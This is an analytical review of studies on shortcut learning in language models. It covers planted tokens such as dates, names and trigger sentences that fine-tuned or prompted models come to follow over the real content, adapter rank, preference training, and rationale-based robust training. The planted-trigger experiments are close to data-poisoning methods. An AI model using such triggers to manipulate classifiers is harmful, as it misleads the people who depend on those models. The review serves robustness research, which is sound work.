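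BERT picks a label with an output layer that starts from random values, so it has to learn what the labels mean from the planted data. Llama writes the label as a digit, and its pretraining data included many reviews with ratings. A shortcut helps a model less if it can already rate reviews before fine-tuning. This could explain the small gaps on Yelp even if Llama is not generally resistant to shortcuts.

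Separating these explanations would require training BERT with an adapter or a Llama model without one. Zhou and colleagues did neither, but a later study compared adapters of different sizes with full fine-tuning.

### A single token and the size of the adapter

Mateos Salles and colleagues used models from three families: Snowflake Arctic (22 and 335 million parameters), Apple's OpenELM (270 million and 3 billion) and Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion). The four datasets were film reviews from IMDB, financial news, multiple-choice common-sense questions, and biographies labelled by occupation. They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts with a particular label.

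Their simplest experiment is the most convincing evidence that a single date can override what a review says. They added one date to every training review with a given label and fine-tuned a model with a rank-64 adapter. They then added a date to each of the 25,000 test reviews, half of which are positive and half negative. The model gave label 0 to 24,686 of them (98.7%) when the training dates had appeared with label 0, and label 1 to 24,488 (98.0%) when they had appeared with label 1.

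Most of their other results instead compare balanced accuracy (the average of the per-label accuracies) on a clean test set and on a "spurious" one, where the tokens appear with the same label as in training and in the same share of its texts. Because the tokens never point to the wrong label, the gap between the two scores measures how much the model gains when the shortcut works, not how much it loses when the link is reversed.

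The next table shows these gaps in percentage points for IMDB. Half of the reviews with one label contain inserted tokens, and the number inserted is 10% of the review's length. The last column is for full fine-tuning, where the paper doesn't state how many tokens were inserted, so it is less comparable with the other columns.

| Model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
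| Arctic, 22M | 20.14 | 8.26 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| Arctic, 335M | 11.61 | 4.59 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
| OpenELM, 270M | 18.51 | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| OpenELM, 3B | 8.64 | 2.03 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 6.23 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | not tested |

Larger adapters have smaller gaps here, but they usually have larger gaps when only a single token is inserted. For the larger Arctic model, the gap rises from 0.67 points at rank 1 to 3.00 at rank 64 when the token is a country name, and from 0.74 to 2.84 when it is an HTML tag. With a date, it falls slightly, from 4.21 to 3.62. Mateos Salles and colleagues attribute the reversal to capacity, arguing that a small adapter can't memorise a weak shortcut, while a large one has room to learn the real task alongside a strong shortcut.

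A simpler explanation is that the rank-1 adapters hadn't finished learning. The smallest Arctic model was trained for 500 steps. When the researchers extended this to 30,000 steps, its gap fell from 20.14 to 5.27 points at rank 1 and from 6.97 to 4.34 at rank 64, which removed most of the difference between the ranks. An adapter that learns slowly would pick up a conspicuous shortcut before the real task, and might not yet have learned a single-token one. That would explain both halves of the reversal. The paper correctly concludes that longer training doesn't solve the problem, though longer training did remove about three quarters of the largest gap.

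The trend also has exceptions on the other datasets. On the common-sense questions, the 3-billion-parameter OpenELM model's gap rises from 4.6 points at rank 1 to 8.76 at rank 64, even with many inserted tokens. On financial news and biographies, the smallest Arctic model's gap is exactly zero at rank 1, probably because it hadn't learned anything yet, including the shortcut.

### Why small gaps in this study prove little

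The gap in balanced accuracy between the two test sets can't exceed 50/*k* points for a task with *k* labels, a limit the paper doesn't mention. The test sets differ only in the texts with inserted tokens, which are half of the texts with one of the labels and so account for 1/(2*k*) of the balanced accuracy. The limit is 25 points for IMDB (two labels), 16.7 for financial news (three), 10 for the common-sense questions (five) and 1.8 for the biographies (28).

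The common-sense results confirm this. Several models have a gap of exactly 10.04 points, which is the limit plus a little rounding in the number of altered texts. These models got all the altered questions right with the tokens and none right without them, so even a 10-point gap on this dataset means total dependence on the tokens.

For strong models, a small gain from the planted tokens doesn't establish robustness. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gains only 0.95 points on IMDB at rank 1, but it already gets 96% of the altered reviews right without the tokens, so it can't gain more than 1 point from them. It could be ignoring the tokens or following them every time. Only a test in which the tokens point to the wrong label, such as the anti-test set in the Zhou benchmark, could distinguish the two.

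Large gaps are still informative. Mateos Salles and colleagues also tested Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model released in 2025, and found a gap of 12.3 points on IMDB. That is about half of the maximum, so the model must have misclassified at least half of the altered reviews when the dates were missing. A model of this size should easily classify the sentiment of film reviews, but fine-tuning on the planted data had made it bad at the task.

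### Do adapters make the problem worse?

Despite its title, *LoRA Users Beware* doesn't show that LoRA is riskier than full fine-tuning. In the table above, the two 3-billion-parameter models have much larger gaps after full fine-tuning (14.79 points for OpenELM and 6.23 for Llama) than with any adapter. For the three smaller models, full fine-tuning gives about the same gaps as a rank-64 adapter.

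If this holds more generally, it matters for the comparison between BERT and Llama. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama models with high-rank adapters (they tried ranks of 64, 128 and 256), so some of the models' apparent robustness might come from the adapters.

*Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) reports contrary evidence. Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion on CivilComments, where mentions of identity groups are correlated with the label "toxic". For the smallest model, LoRA was close to full fine-tuning in both accuracy and reliance on the shortcut, and ranks from 16 to 256 made little difference. However, the shortcut was natural rather than planted, and the study tested no ranks below 16, the range where most of the change on IMDB occurred. Together, the two studies suggest that rank matters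 little once the adapter is large enough to learn the task, but they leave open whether full fine-tuning is worse.

Mateos Salles and colleagues also tried to clean the data by having a language model paraphrase the texts, which removed many inserted tokens and lowered the share of successful manipulations from 50.1% to 18.8%. Tokens that could pass as part of the text often survived, since a paraphrasing model cannot identify a name, for example, as irrelevant. When "Einstein" marked one label and "Tokyo" the other, Qwen2-7B kept the names in 76% of its paraphrases, and the surviving names successfully manipulated the classifier 83% of the time.

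### Three ways to train on flawed answers

The experiments described so far train models to label texts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* tests the effect of planting a feature in the answers that a model learns to write. It compares three training methods on instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a good answer token by token. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. For a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, it minimises

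−log σ(β[log π(*y*₁|*x*)/π₀(*y*₁|*x*) − log π(*y*₂|*x*)/π₀(*y*₂|*x*)]),

where π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the model before training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may move away from its starting point. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs. Each answer is simply marked as good or bad, and the training objective is based on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

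The researchers planted nine patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one pattern, the chosen answers to questions about a document contain a date and the rejected ones do not. The table shows the average accuracy of the three models with 10% and then 90% planted data. It omits two further instruction-following tasks because almost every model failed them at both levels.

| Task and pattern in the chosen answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
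|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, contains certain words | 0.551, 0.567 | 0.775, 0.781 | 0.802, 0.807 |
| Maths, result always between 1 and 5 | 0.538, 0.643 | 0.787, 0.779 | 0.800, 0.751 |
| Document, contains certain words | 0.466, 0.469 | 0.305, 0.307 | 0.311, 0.306 |
| Document, contains a date | 0.399, 0.423 | 0.311, 0.302 | 0.304, 0.317 |
| Document, answer always late in the text | 0.439, 0.320 | 0.305, 0.301 | 0.302, 0.290 |
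| Document, always "no answer" | 0.465, 0.108 | 0.309, 0.284 | 0.307, 0.200 |
| Instructions, vocabulary of three words | 0.385, 0.329 | 0.401, 0.371 | 0.384, 0.399 |

The planted words and dates made almost no difference to accuracy, which changed by less than 3 points in all nine comparisons and rose more often than it fell. The large losses came from data that directly trained the wrong behaviour. When 90% of the chosen answers were "no answer", SFT models learned to give no answer, and the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell the most, from 0.472 to 0.070.

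The test prompts were ordinary ones that never put the planted feature in conflict with the correct answer, so the results don't show that large models resist planted words. A model that had learned to put a date in every reply could still reply correctly. To measure reliance, the researchers would have had to test whether the model chose a wrong answer with a date over a right answer without one.

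The paper concludes that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in maths, while SFT is better for questions about documents. But the DPO and KTO models may have resisted the planted data mainly because they learned little from any of the data. They went through it once, while the SFT models went through it three times with a learning rate four to seven times as high. DPO also scored between 0.30 and 0.31 on the document tasks in seven of eight cases, whichever pattern had been planted, which suggests that training barely changed the model. The untrained models' scores would show whether this explanation is right, but the results don't include them.

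Larger models were more accurate in maths, but size didn't clearly change the effect of the planted data. With KTO and the planted words, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy went from 0.898 to 0.904 and the smallest model's from 0.696 to 0.702. The researchers call their evidence on size inconclusive.

### Newer models and stronger shortcuts

More recent models can also depend on a planted shortcut when it is reliable enough. Sun and Troitskii put a marker in front of every negative IMDB review and no positive one, then fine-tuned the small Qwen2.5 model. On a test set where the marker was equally common in both kinds of review, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was about 0.51, roughly chance. The same model had reached about 0.87 before fine-tuning.

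The reviews still express opinions, so Sun and Troitskii aren't quite accurate in describing the marker as the only signal available to learn from. But once a model follows a marker that is always right, it makes no more errors on the training data, so training doesn't push it to use the opinions as well. "Honestly" in the Yelp data is a much weaker guide, with 40% accuracy on its own, which may be one reason the Llama models lose so little there.

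*FiLoRA* (2026) compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompting alone, and found that removing spurious features from the input substantially changed the predictions of all three.

Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned small versions of Qwen2.5, released in 2024, and Gemma 3, released in 2025. They did not fine-tune any of the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown whether those models would behave the same way after fine-tuning on planted data.

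### How much the real task matters

A model can rely on a planted shortcut even when almost all of its parameters are frozen. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the pretrained parameters of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained a single linear layer on top. They inserted tokens throughout each text, and these tokens agreed with the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. They also made 20% of the labels wrong so that the text itself would predict the label no more reliably than the tokens did.

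When the tokens always pointed to the wrong label, accuracy was 0.117 for judging whether book reviews were helpful and 0.147 for telling thrillers from romances. Guessing would give 0.5 on both tasks. Accuracy was 0.417 for sorting news articles into four topics. The fixed representation already contained information about the tokens, and the linear layer only had to give it weight.

They then created the correlation in two other ways, by letting a hidden coin flip influence both the label and the token, and by selecting texts in which a feature happened to agree with the label. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way did worse each time, but no way of creating the correlation was consistently the most harmful. Selecting texts harmed the news classifier less than the other methods did (0.756) but greatly harmed the film classifier (0.209).

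Their experiment with biographies gives the clearest evidence that models rely more on a shortcut when the classes are similar. They took pairs of professions and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other, then reversed the link in the test data. Average accuracy was 28.3% for the five pairs of professions with the most similar biographies and 58.4% for the five least similar pairs. Accuracy was lowest for attorneys and paralegals, at 8.4%, and reached 77.3% for rappers and paralegals.

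The shortcut was equally strong for every pair, so the difference has to come from the professions. Similarity between professions doesn't explain all of it, as the researchers acknowledge. DJs and nurses have little in common, yet they reached only 47.1%. But the overall pattern matches the results for Llama3-8b, which drops 10 points because of author style on long Yelp reviews and 57 on short comments whose emotion the rewriting had partly obscured.

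## Reliance in instruction-tuned models that are only prompted

Prompting does not change a model's parameters, so a model that is only prompted can get a shortcut from just two sources. It can infer a link between a feature and a label from solved examples in the prompt, but it loses that link when the prompt is removed. It may also have learned the link during pretraining or instruction tuning, and to test for this, researchers need only add the feature to the text that the model classifies.

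When researchers plant a shortcut in the prompt's examples, they test whether the model picks up a link they chose. When they plant a feature only in the text to classify, they test for a link the model already has, so they have to guess which label it associates with the feature. If the score then falls, the cause may be that association or just damage to the text.

### Learning a link from the prompt

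Tang and colleagues introduced the first design in 2023. They tested GPT-2 and Meta's OPT models, none of them instruction-tuned, mostly with four solved examples in the prompt. They appended a trigger to the examples with one label, and then to test texts with the other label. The trigger was either a common word (they give it as "water" in one place and "movie" in another) or the sentence "This is a shortcut."

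The next table shows the OPT results averaged over three datasets of reviews and one of offensive posts. Losses are percentage-point drops from accuracy on the original texts.

| Model | Original accuracy | Loss with the word | Loss with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT, 2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT, 13B | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

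All four models clearly learn the link. Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely on shortcuts more, but the evidence for this is weak. With the word, the trend depends almost entirely on the 13B model, and with the sentence there is hardly any trend. The smaller GPT-2 model loses only about 1 point of accuracy with the word while the larger one loses 34, but the smaller one was already near chance, at 50 to 52% accuracy on two-label tasks.

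The paper claims that model size has the same effect in information extraction, where models had to find a director's name or a departure date and the trigger marked the answer in the examples. The OPT results contradict this, since the 13B model loses less performance than the 1.3B model in all four comparisons.

The models could learn to link a trigger to a label from a single example. With eight examples in the prompt, a trigger in one of them hurt performance more than a trigger in four, even though the trigger always came with the same label and was therefore equally reliable in both cases. It had the most effect at the end of the text and the least at a random position. Choosing better examples didn't help, but adding more examples reduced the drop in performance.

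Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, found that adding examples to the prompt usually made models rely more on text length as a shortcut. They filled the prompt with the longest texts of one label and the shortest of the other, then checked whether accuracy for each label depended on the length of the test text. Models generally began to show the bias at around eight examples. This may differ from the results for trigger words because a difference in length only becomes apparent over several examples, while a trigger word is visible in one. They found no consistent effect of model size among OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

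The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 200 examples in which text length correlated with the label, then prompted it with 16 examples in which the correlation was reversed. The prompt examples counteracted the bias from fine-tuning, so a prompt can weaken a spurious correlation that a model has already learned as well as create a new one.

### Carrying a link from training

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) puts the shortcuts in the text that the model has to classify. Its benchmark, Shortcut Suite, covers six types of shortcut and mainly uses natural language inference.

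Three types involve matching words. In the lexical overlap data, the second sentence reuses words from the first, as in "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and "The actor encouraged the lawyer". The second sentence repeats an unbroken stretch of the first in the subsequence data, and a complete grammatical unit of the first in the constituent data. Yuan and colleagues took these pairs from HANS, a dataset designed to detect models that answer "entailment" whenever the words match.

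They made the other three types by altering pairs from MNLI. For negation, they added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence. For position, they repeated a phrase such as "and red is red" five times at various places. For style, they rewrote the first sentence in Biblical English.

The word-matching types are the most convincing as shortcuts because they predict which mistake a model will make, and negation does too. With negation added, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% on the unaltered pairs to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often, as it would if it associated negative words with that label. Some of the loss may have another cause. The added phrases are supposed to be true whatever the first sentence says, but one is the questionable "and history never change", and a strict reader might call any added claim about colours "neutral".

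Position and style don't predict any particular wrong answer. In a published review of the paper, Lituiev (2025) asks why Biblical English should count as a shortcut rather than a disturbance. The objection is fair because a shortcut needs a link between the style and a label.

Shortcut Suite has four metrics besides accuracy. One is the model's stated confidence, which rarely fell below 60% and was often far above its accuracy. The other three grade the model's written explanations. Semantic fidelity is the similarity between the prompt and the response, as measured with BERT. Internal consistency is the share of explanations in which no two steps are likely to contradict each other, according to a separate inference model. Explanation quality is the average of these two.

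Lituiev points out that nobody checked the explanation scores against human ratings. The consistency score is also strict, since a five-step explanation contains ten pairs of steps and fails if even one pair is flagged. The inference model that checks the steps might also be prone to the shortcuts under study.

### Do larger models carry more shortcuts?

Yuan and colleagues report that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in both zero-shot prompting (an instruction alone) and few-shot prompting (an instruction with solved examples). Lituiev calls this claim "Not uniformly supported" and finds the pattern only in the few-shot results for Llama 2 and on two shortcut types for Llama 3.

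The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, in that order. For the word-matching types, it covers only the pairs whose correct answer is not "entailment". The last column is for zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model is told to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers.

| Data | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought |
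|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 42.1, 54.3, 57.7 | 40.2, 59.1, 57.8 | 48.0, 56.3, 60.3 |
| Lexical overlap | 40.0, 42.2, 40.7 | 75.3, 48.5, 3.6 | 46.0, 74.6, 69.7 |
| Subsequence | 46.4, 6.0, 53.8 | 59.5, 12.4, 3.1 | 42.1, 56.8, 44.7 |
| Constituent | 25.4, 0.8, 34.9 | 33.1, 12.1, 1.6 | 34.1, 41.7, 25.3 |
| Negation | 37.7, 54.6, 52.4 | 37.0, 50.3, 45.2 | 43.8, 49.2, 56.6 |
| Position | 39.3, 55.4, 53.9 | 39.4, 54.0, 53.7 | 45.5, 52.0, 53.7 |
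| Style | 39.6, 53.8, 52.7 | 38.6, 53.3, 50.8 | 47.5, 48.8, 52.3 |

Lituiev is right. In the zero-shot column, the 70B model beats the 7B model on every row. The clear evidence for the claim comes from few-shot prompting with matching words, where the 70B model answers "entailment" almost every time. The 70B model scores 57.8% on the unaltered pairs, where always answering "entailment" would score 33%, so this isn't just a general preference for that answer.

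For negation, position and style, the 70B model is more accurate than the 7B model, but its accuracy drops slightly more from its own result on the unaltered pairs. The 7B model has less room to drop because it starts not far above chance.

Results for other models don't support a general rule either. In zero-shot tests, the 70B Llama 3 model does much worse than the 8B model on constituents (11.1% against 40.1%) and somewhat worse on subsequences, but better on the other four types. A sentiment task with an added negative phrase is closer to ordinary text classification, and there the larger Llama 2 models lose less (8.0 points for the 7B model, 4.1 for 13B and 0.7 for 70B).

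The few-shot results also show that harmless-looking examples can strengthen a shortcut the model already had. On the lexical overlap pairs that are not entailments, GPT-3.5 scored 83.8% with no examples, 38.7% with examples from MNLI, and 90.3% with examples from the overlap data itself. Compared with no examples, those from the shortcut data lowered scores only on the non-entailment pairs with subsequences and constituents, by no more than about 5 points, and raised them on everything else. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even these examples are worse than none.

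### Does reasoning in writing help?

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that chain-of-thought prompting notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, and Lituiev accepts this, but the results are less clear. On the non-entailment pairs with matching words, eight models were tested on three shortcut types, which gives 24 comparisons. In zero-shot prompting, accuracy was higher with a chain of thought in 11 comparisons, lower in 12 and 100% either way in one. When the prompt also contained solved examples, accuracy was higher with a chain of thought in 16 and lower in 8.

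The evidence that reasoning helps is better for negation, position and style. Reasoning reduced the accuracy loss relative to the unaltered pairs for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro on all three types. GPT-4's loss from negation fell from 31.3 to 23.0 points. Reasoning also raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on all three types of added phrase, but raised it more on the unaltered pairs, so the model's losses grew.

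Accuracy on the non-entailment pairs alone can mislead as well, because a model can raise it just by answering "entailment" less often. With a chain of thought, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 48.3% to 75.7% on the non-entailment pairs with subsequences but fell from 88.3% to 46.9% on the entailment pairs, which lowered the average of the two by 7 points.

The shortcut can also appear in a written chain of thought. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini Pro inferred that the professor had recommended the bankers, and its stated reason was that the two sentences were identical.

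### Sentence structure and subject matter

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied the link between a request's grammatical structure and its topic. If most geography questions in the training data have the same sequence of parts of speech, a model may use that sequence to recognise the task and rely less on the words.

To separate structure from meaning, Shaib and colleagues rewrote each prompt in four ways. Three versions keep the structure but change the words. "Where is Paris located?" becomes "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" with synonyms, "Where is Paris undefined?" with an antonym, and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with random words of the same part of speech. The fourth is a paraphrase, "Can you tell me where to find Paris?", which keeps the meaning but changes the structure. A model that answers "France" to the random-word version may be relying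 on the structure, but it may also have memorised that Paris goes with France. Shaib and colleagues therefore also used structures from other subjects, which should break a link between structure and subject but not a memorised pair.

Researchers planted a link between sentence structure and kind of fact by fine-tuning OLMo 2, a family of open models, on data in which each kind of fact had its own structure. For the instruction-tuned versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, accuracy was 0.93, 0.92 and 0.94 with the usual structure, and 0.42, 0.51 and 0.40 with a structure from another kind of fact. Substituting antonyms had little effect with the usual structure, and accuracy was still at least 0.90.

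They then prompted four models, without further training, on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data. The table shows accuracy on instructions reworded with synonyms, first "in-domain" and then "cross-domain".

| Model | Tweet sentiment | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.61, 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00, 0.44 | 0.53, 0.22 |
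| GPT-4o | 0.69, 0.36 | 0.44, 0.21 |

These drops are weaker evidence than those from the planted data. Shaib and colleagues didn't know which structures the models had seen with which subjects, so they counted an instruction as in-domain for a text if the model had answered correctly with the instruction's original wording, and as cross-domain if it had not. A synonym version is nearly the same instruction, so a model will do better with synonym versions of instructions it has already followed successfully, regardless of why the others failed.

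The pattern for OLMo 2 also doesn't match the paper's description of a structural shortcut, which requires high in-domain scores even when the instruction has lost its meaning. On tweet sentiment, OLMo 2 scored 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words, so it seems more likely to be linking particular words to the task. Some samples may also be tiny. Llama 4 Maverick's in-domain scores on that task are all multiples of one sixth, as they would be if they came from six prompts.

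Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they can't confirm that these models trained on FlanV2. They tested no reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o (2024) and Llama 4 Maverick (2025) are the newest models in any of these prompting experiments. None of the experiments tests the leading models of 2026, or applies the Tang design, which plants a trigger in the examples, to a large instruction-tuned model.

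### Does it help to name the task?

A prompt can specify whether the label refers to a beer's palate or its aroma, even when the two ratings always agree in the examples.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which of two features models rely on when both predict the label equally well. They prompted GPT-3 and an instruction-tuned version of it, text-davinci-002, with 16 such examples. For instance, texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and texts labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. They then tested the models on texts where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

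GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned version both relied much more on sentiment than on subject, length or punctuation, even without an instruction. On natural language inference, GPT-3 tended to rely on surface features such as overlapping words, while the instruction-tuned version tended to perform the intended task. A model is therefore less likely to rely on a shortcut when it is already biased towards the intended feature.

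Naming a feature in the prompt clearly influences a model that can follow instructions, but does not fully determine which feature it uses. When the prompt named the real task, the instruction-tuned model followed it in about 71% of the conflicting cases, up from 59%. These averages exclude sentiment, where there was almost no room for improvement. GPT-3 rose only from 39.5% to 41.1%. When the prompt named one of the other features, such as length, the instruction-tuned model followed that feature in about 55% of cases, up from 30.5%.

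*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested people and models on two labelled sentences whose labels fitted either of two rules, such as "mentions an animal" and "mentions an outdoor location". When an instruction stated the intended rule, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks. The large models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which had been trained on human feedback, came close. Smaller models with such training and large models without it did relatively poorly.

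The models in both studies date from 2022 or earlier. More recent evidence comes from a different task, predicting numbers by linear regression. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculated how many examples would help an ideal learner as much as a description of the task. In one setting with five unknown coefficients, a very specific description was worth about 106 examples if it always described the right task, but fewer than 5 if it had a one-in-ten chance of describing the wrong one. The language models they tested made far too little use of specific descriptions when they answered directly, but most came close to the ideal when they could reason first. If classification works the same way, naming the task should help most in models that reason before answering, but nobody has tested this with a planted shortcut.

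Describing the task clearly helps less when the model learned the spurious correlation in training. The chain-of-thought prompt of Yuan and colleagues defines "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral", but GPT-4 still labeled 39% of the non-entailment pairs "entailment" when the hypothesis was a subsequence of the premise.

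## How robust training methods work

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss over the training examples. The loss on one example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Using a planted word lowers this average if the word helps predict the label, so ordinary training does not discourage the model from using it. Robust training methods change the model's input, how much each example counts, or how far the model may move from its pretrained state.

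Zhou and colleagues tested three robust training methods. Attention-to-rationale (A2R) predicts from a selected sentence, and causal rationalization (CR) from selected words. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) gives extra weight to examples that an ordinary model gets wrong.

### A2R: predicting from one sentence

A2R comes from research on explaining predictions. A selector reads the whole text and picks a small part of it, called the rationale, and a predictor then sees only that part. The simplest version trains the two together to minimise

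E[ℓ(*Y*, *f*(*M* ∘ *X*))],

where *X* is the text, *M* is the selector's mask of zeros and ones, *M* ∘ *X* is what remains of the text, *f* is the predictor, *Y* is the label and ℓ is the loss.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, showed that this training can get stuck. Suppose the selector starts by picking the less informative of two sentences in a review. The predictor then learns to read only that sentence. If the selector tries the better sentence, the predictor does badly because it hasn't been trained on such sentences, and the selector goes back to its first choice. In their example, the loss is 1 if the selector and predictor both use the better sentence, 2 if both use the worse one, and 10 or 20 if they disagree. Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this problem interlocking because neither part can improve by changing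 alone.

They also proved that the loss is concave in the selector's probabilities once the predictor has adapted to them. The loss can therefore rise and then fall as the probability of picking the better sentence increases, so training may reduce the loss by making the selector less likely to pick that sentence.

A2R adds a second predictor to prevent this. The selector gives every sentence a weight, and the weights sum to one. The first predictor sees only the selected sentence, while the second sees all the sentences in proportion to their weights. There are two objectives:

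- The first predictor minimises *L*₁ + η·JS.
- The selector and the second predictor minimise *L*₂ + η·JS.

Here *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the losses of the two predictors, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much their predicted probabilities differ. The constant η is normally 1. Because the second predictor receives some input from every sentence, it can learn that another sentence is more useful and shift the weights towards that sentence. At test time, A2R uses only the first predictor.

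Yu and colleagues tested this on beer reviews labelled by aroma, with a comma or full stop planted at the start of the first sentence. The punctuation matched the label 80% of the time. The simple version picked the first sentence in 99.9% of the test reviews and A2R picked it in 29.8%, although that sentence contained the real evidence in only 0.5% of the reviews.

A2R can still get stuck. After Yu and colleagues first trained the predictor for 20 passes on only the opening sentence of each review, A2R picked that sentence in 97% of the palate reviews. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) notes that A2R is not guaranteed to escape. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, avoid the problem by training the selector and predictor separately, with a genetic search.

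But interlocking and shortcut learning are different problems. A2R makes the most predictive sentence easier to find, and it cannot determine whether that sentence is the intended evidence. In the punctuation test, the researchers deliberately kept the shortcut less reliable than the real evidence. If a planted sentence predicted the label better than anything else in the text, A2R would select it even if training worked perfectly.

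### CR: necessary and sufficient words

CR also has a selector and a predictor, but it selects individual tokens and gives each a score meant to separate tokens that cause the label from those that only correlate with it. The score, which *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* takes from causal inference, is the probability that a token is both necessary and sufficient for the label while the rest of the selection stays the same. Roughly, a token is necessary if the label would change without it, and sufficient if adding it would produce the label.

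Nobody can observe which label a text would have had under a different selection, so CR uses a lower bound on this probability. For token *j* and correct label *y*, the bound is

*s*ⱼ = max[0, *P*(*y* | *j* selected) − *P*(*y* | *j* dropped)].

CR estimates both probabilities by running its own predictor with and without the token. It then minimises

prediction loss + η·(sparsity penalty) − μ·(average of log(*s*ⱼ + 1)).

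The sparsity penalty keeps the selection small, and the last term rewards selecting tokens with high scores. To save time, CR computes this average over a random sample of the selected tokens, with a sample size equal to 5% of the text's length. The bound assumes that the text contains everything that affects both the selection and the label.

CR's weakness is that the probabilities come from its own predictor. If the predictor has learned to rely on "honestly", dropping the word lowers the probability of five stars, so the word gets a high score whether or not the predictor should rely on it.

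The paper's simulation uses an easier kind of shortcut. Each example consists of three numbers. The first two determine the label, and the third is a noisy copy of the first. The third adds no information about the label once the first two are known, so the score correctly favours the first two. In the planted data, however, the word "honestly" adds information about the rating that the rest of the review doesn't fully supply.

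The score can be higher for a planted word than for real evidence, because reviewers often express their opinion several times but the benchmark inserts its word only once. Suppose a review contains "great", "awesome" and the planted word "honestly", and the predictor gives five stars a probability of 0.80. Removing "awesome" might lower the probability only to 0.75, a score of 0.05, because "great" is still there. Removing "honestly" might lower it to 0.50, a score of 0.30.

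In practice, the causal score helps with some planted tokens. The researchers planted punctuation that matched the label 80% of the time and counted how often each method selected it. A method identical to CR but without the causal term selected 97.6% of the planted marks for aroma and 23.2% for palate, while CR selected 37.9% and 3.0%. Another method, which has no causal term but shares one encoder between selector and predictor, selected 41.2% and 11.6%, so most of this benefit can be had without the causal score.

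### Which shortcuts should selection remove?

The table gives predictions for the benchmark at full strength, based only on how A2R and CR work.

| Planted shortcut | Should A2R resist it? | Should CR resist it? |
|---|---|---|
| Single term | Partly: the word shares a sentence with real evidence | No: one word has the whole effect |
| Synonym | Partly, for the same reason | Partly: longer phrases spread the effect over several words |
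| Category | Yes: the opening sentence contains no real evidence | No: the place name has the whole effect |
| Register | No: every sentence has the style | Yes: no single word matters much |
| Author | No: every sentence has the style | Partly: words like "thine" stand out |
| Concept occurrence | Yes: the added passage contains no real evidence | Partly: many words reveal the subject |
| Concept correlation | No: both passages fit the label | No: both passages fit the label |

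The two methods differ on the category shortcut because CR can keep both the clue ("Tokyo") and the words of opinion, while A2R has to choose between them. If A2R picks "I wrote this review in Tokyo", it loses the sentence with the reviewer's opinion. On Yelp, the place name alone gives at most 40% accuracy, so this choice usually makes A2R less accurate.

A2R might also do well on this shortcut simply because its networks have trouble recognising the new countries and cities in the test data. They have only about 2 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, and their only pretraining is in the word vectors they start from. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to sentence selection, but a small gap alone can't confirm that.

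A2R may depend on style more than a model that reads the whole review, because the single sentence it selects leaves out most of the evidence about the rating but can still be recognisably Shakespearean. CR selects scattered words, which don't preserve sentence length or structure, so it should weaken the register shortcut in particular.

A selector that picks the most predictive passage may well pick the wrong one under concept correlation. In the main beer experiment of *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, all six methods were more accurate on aroma (82% to 87%) than on palate (74% to 77%). If aroma passages are also easier to judge in the benchmark, the selector should pick them more often, because aroma ratings always match the label at λ = 1.

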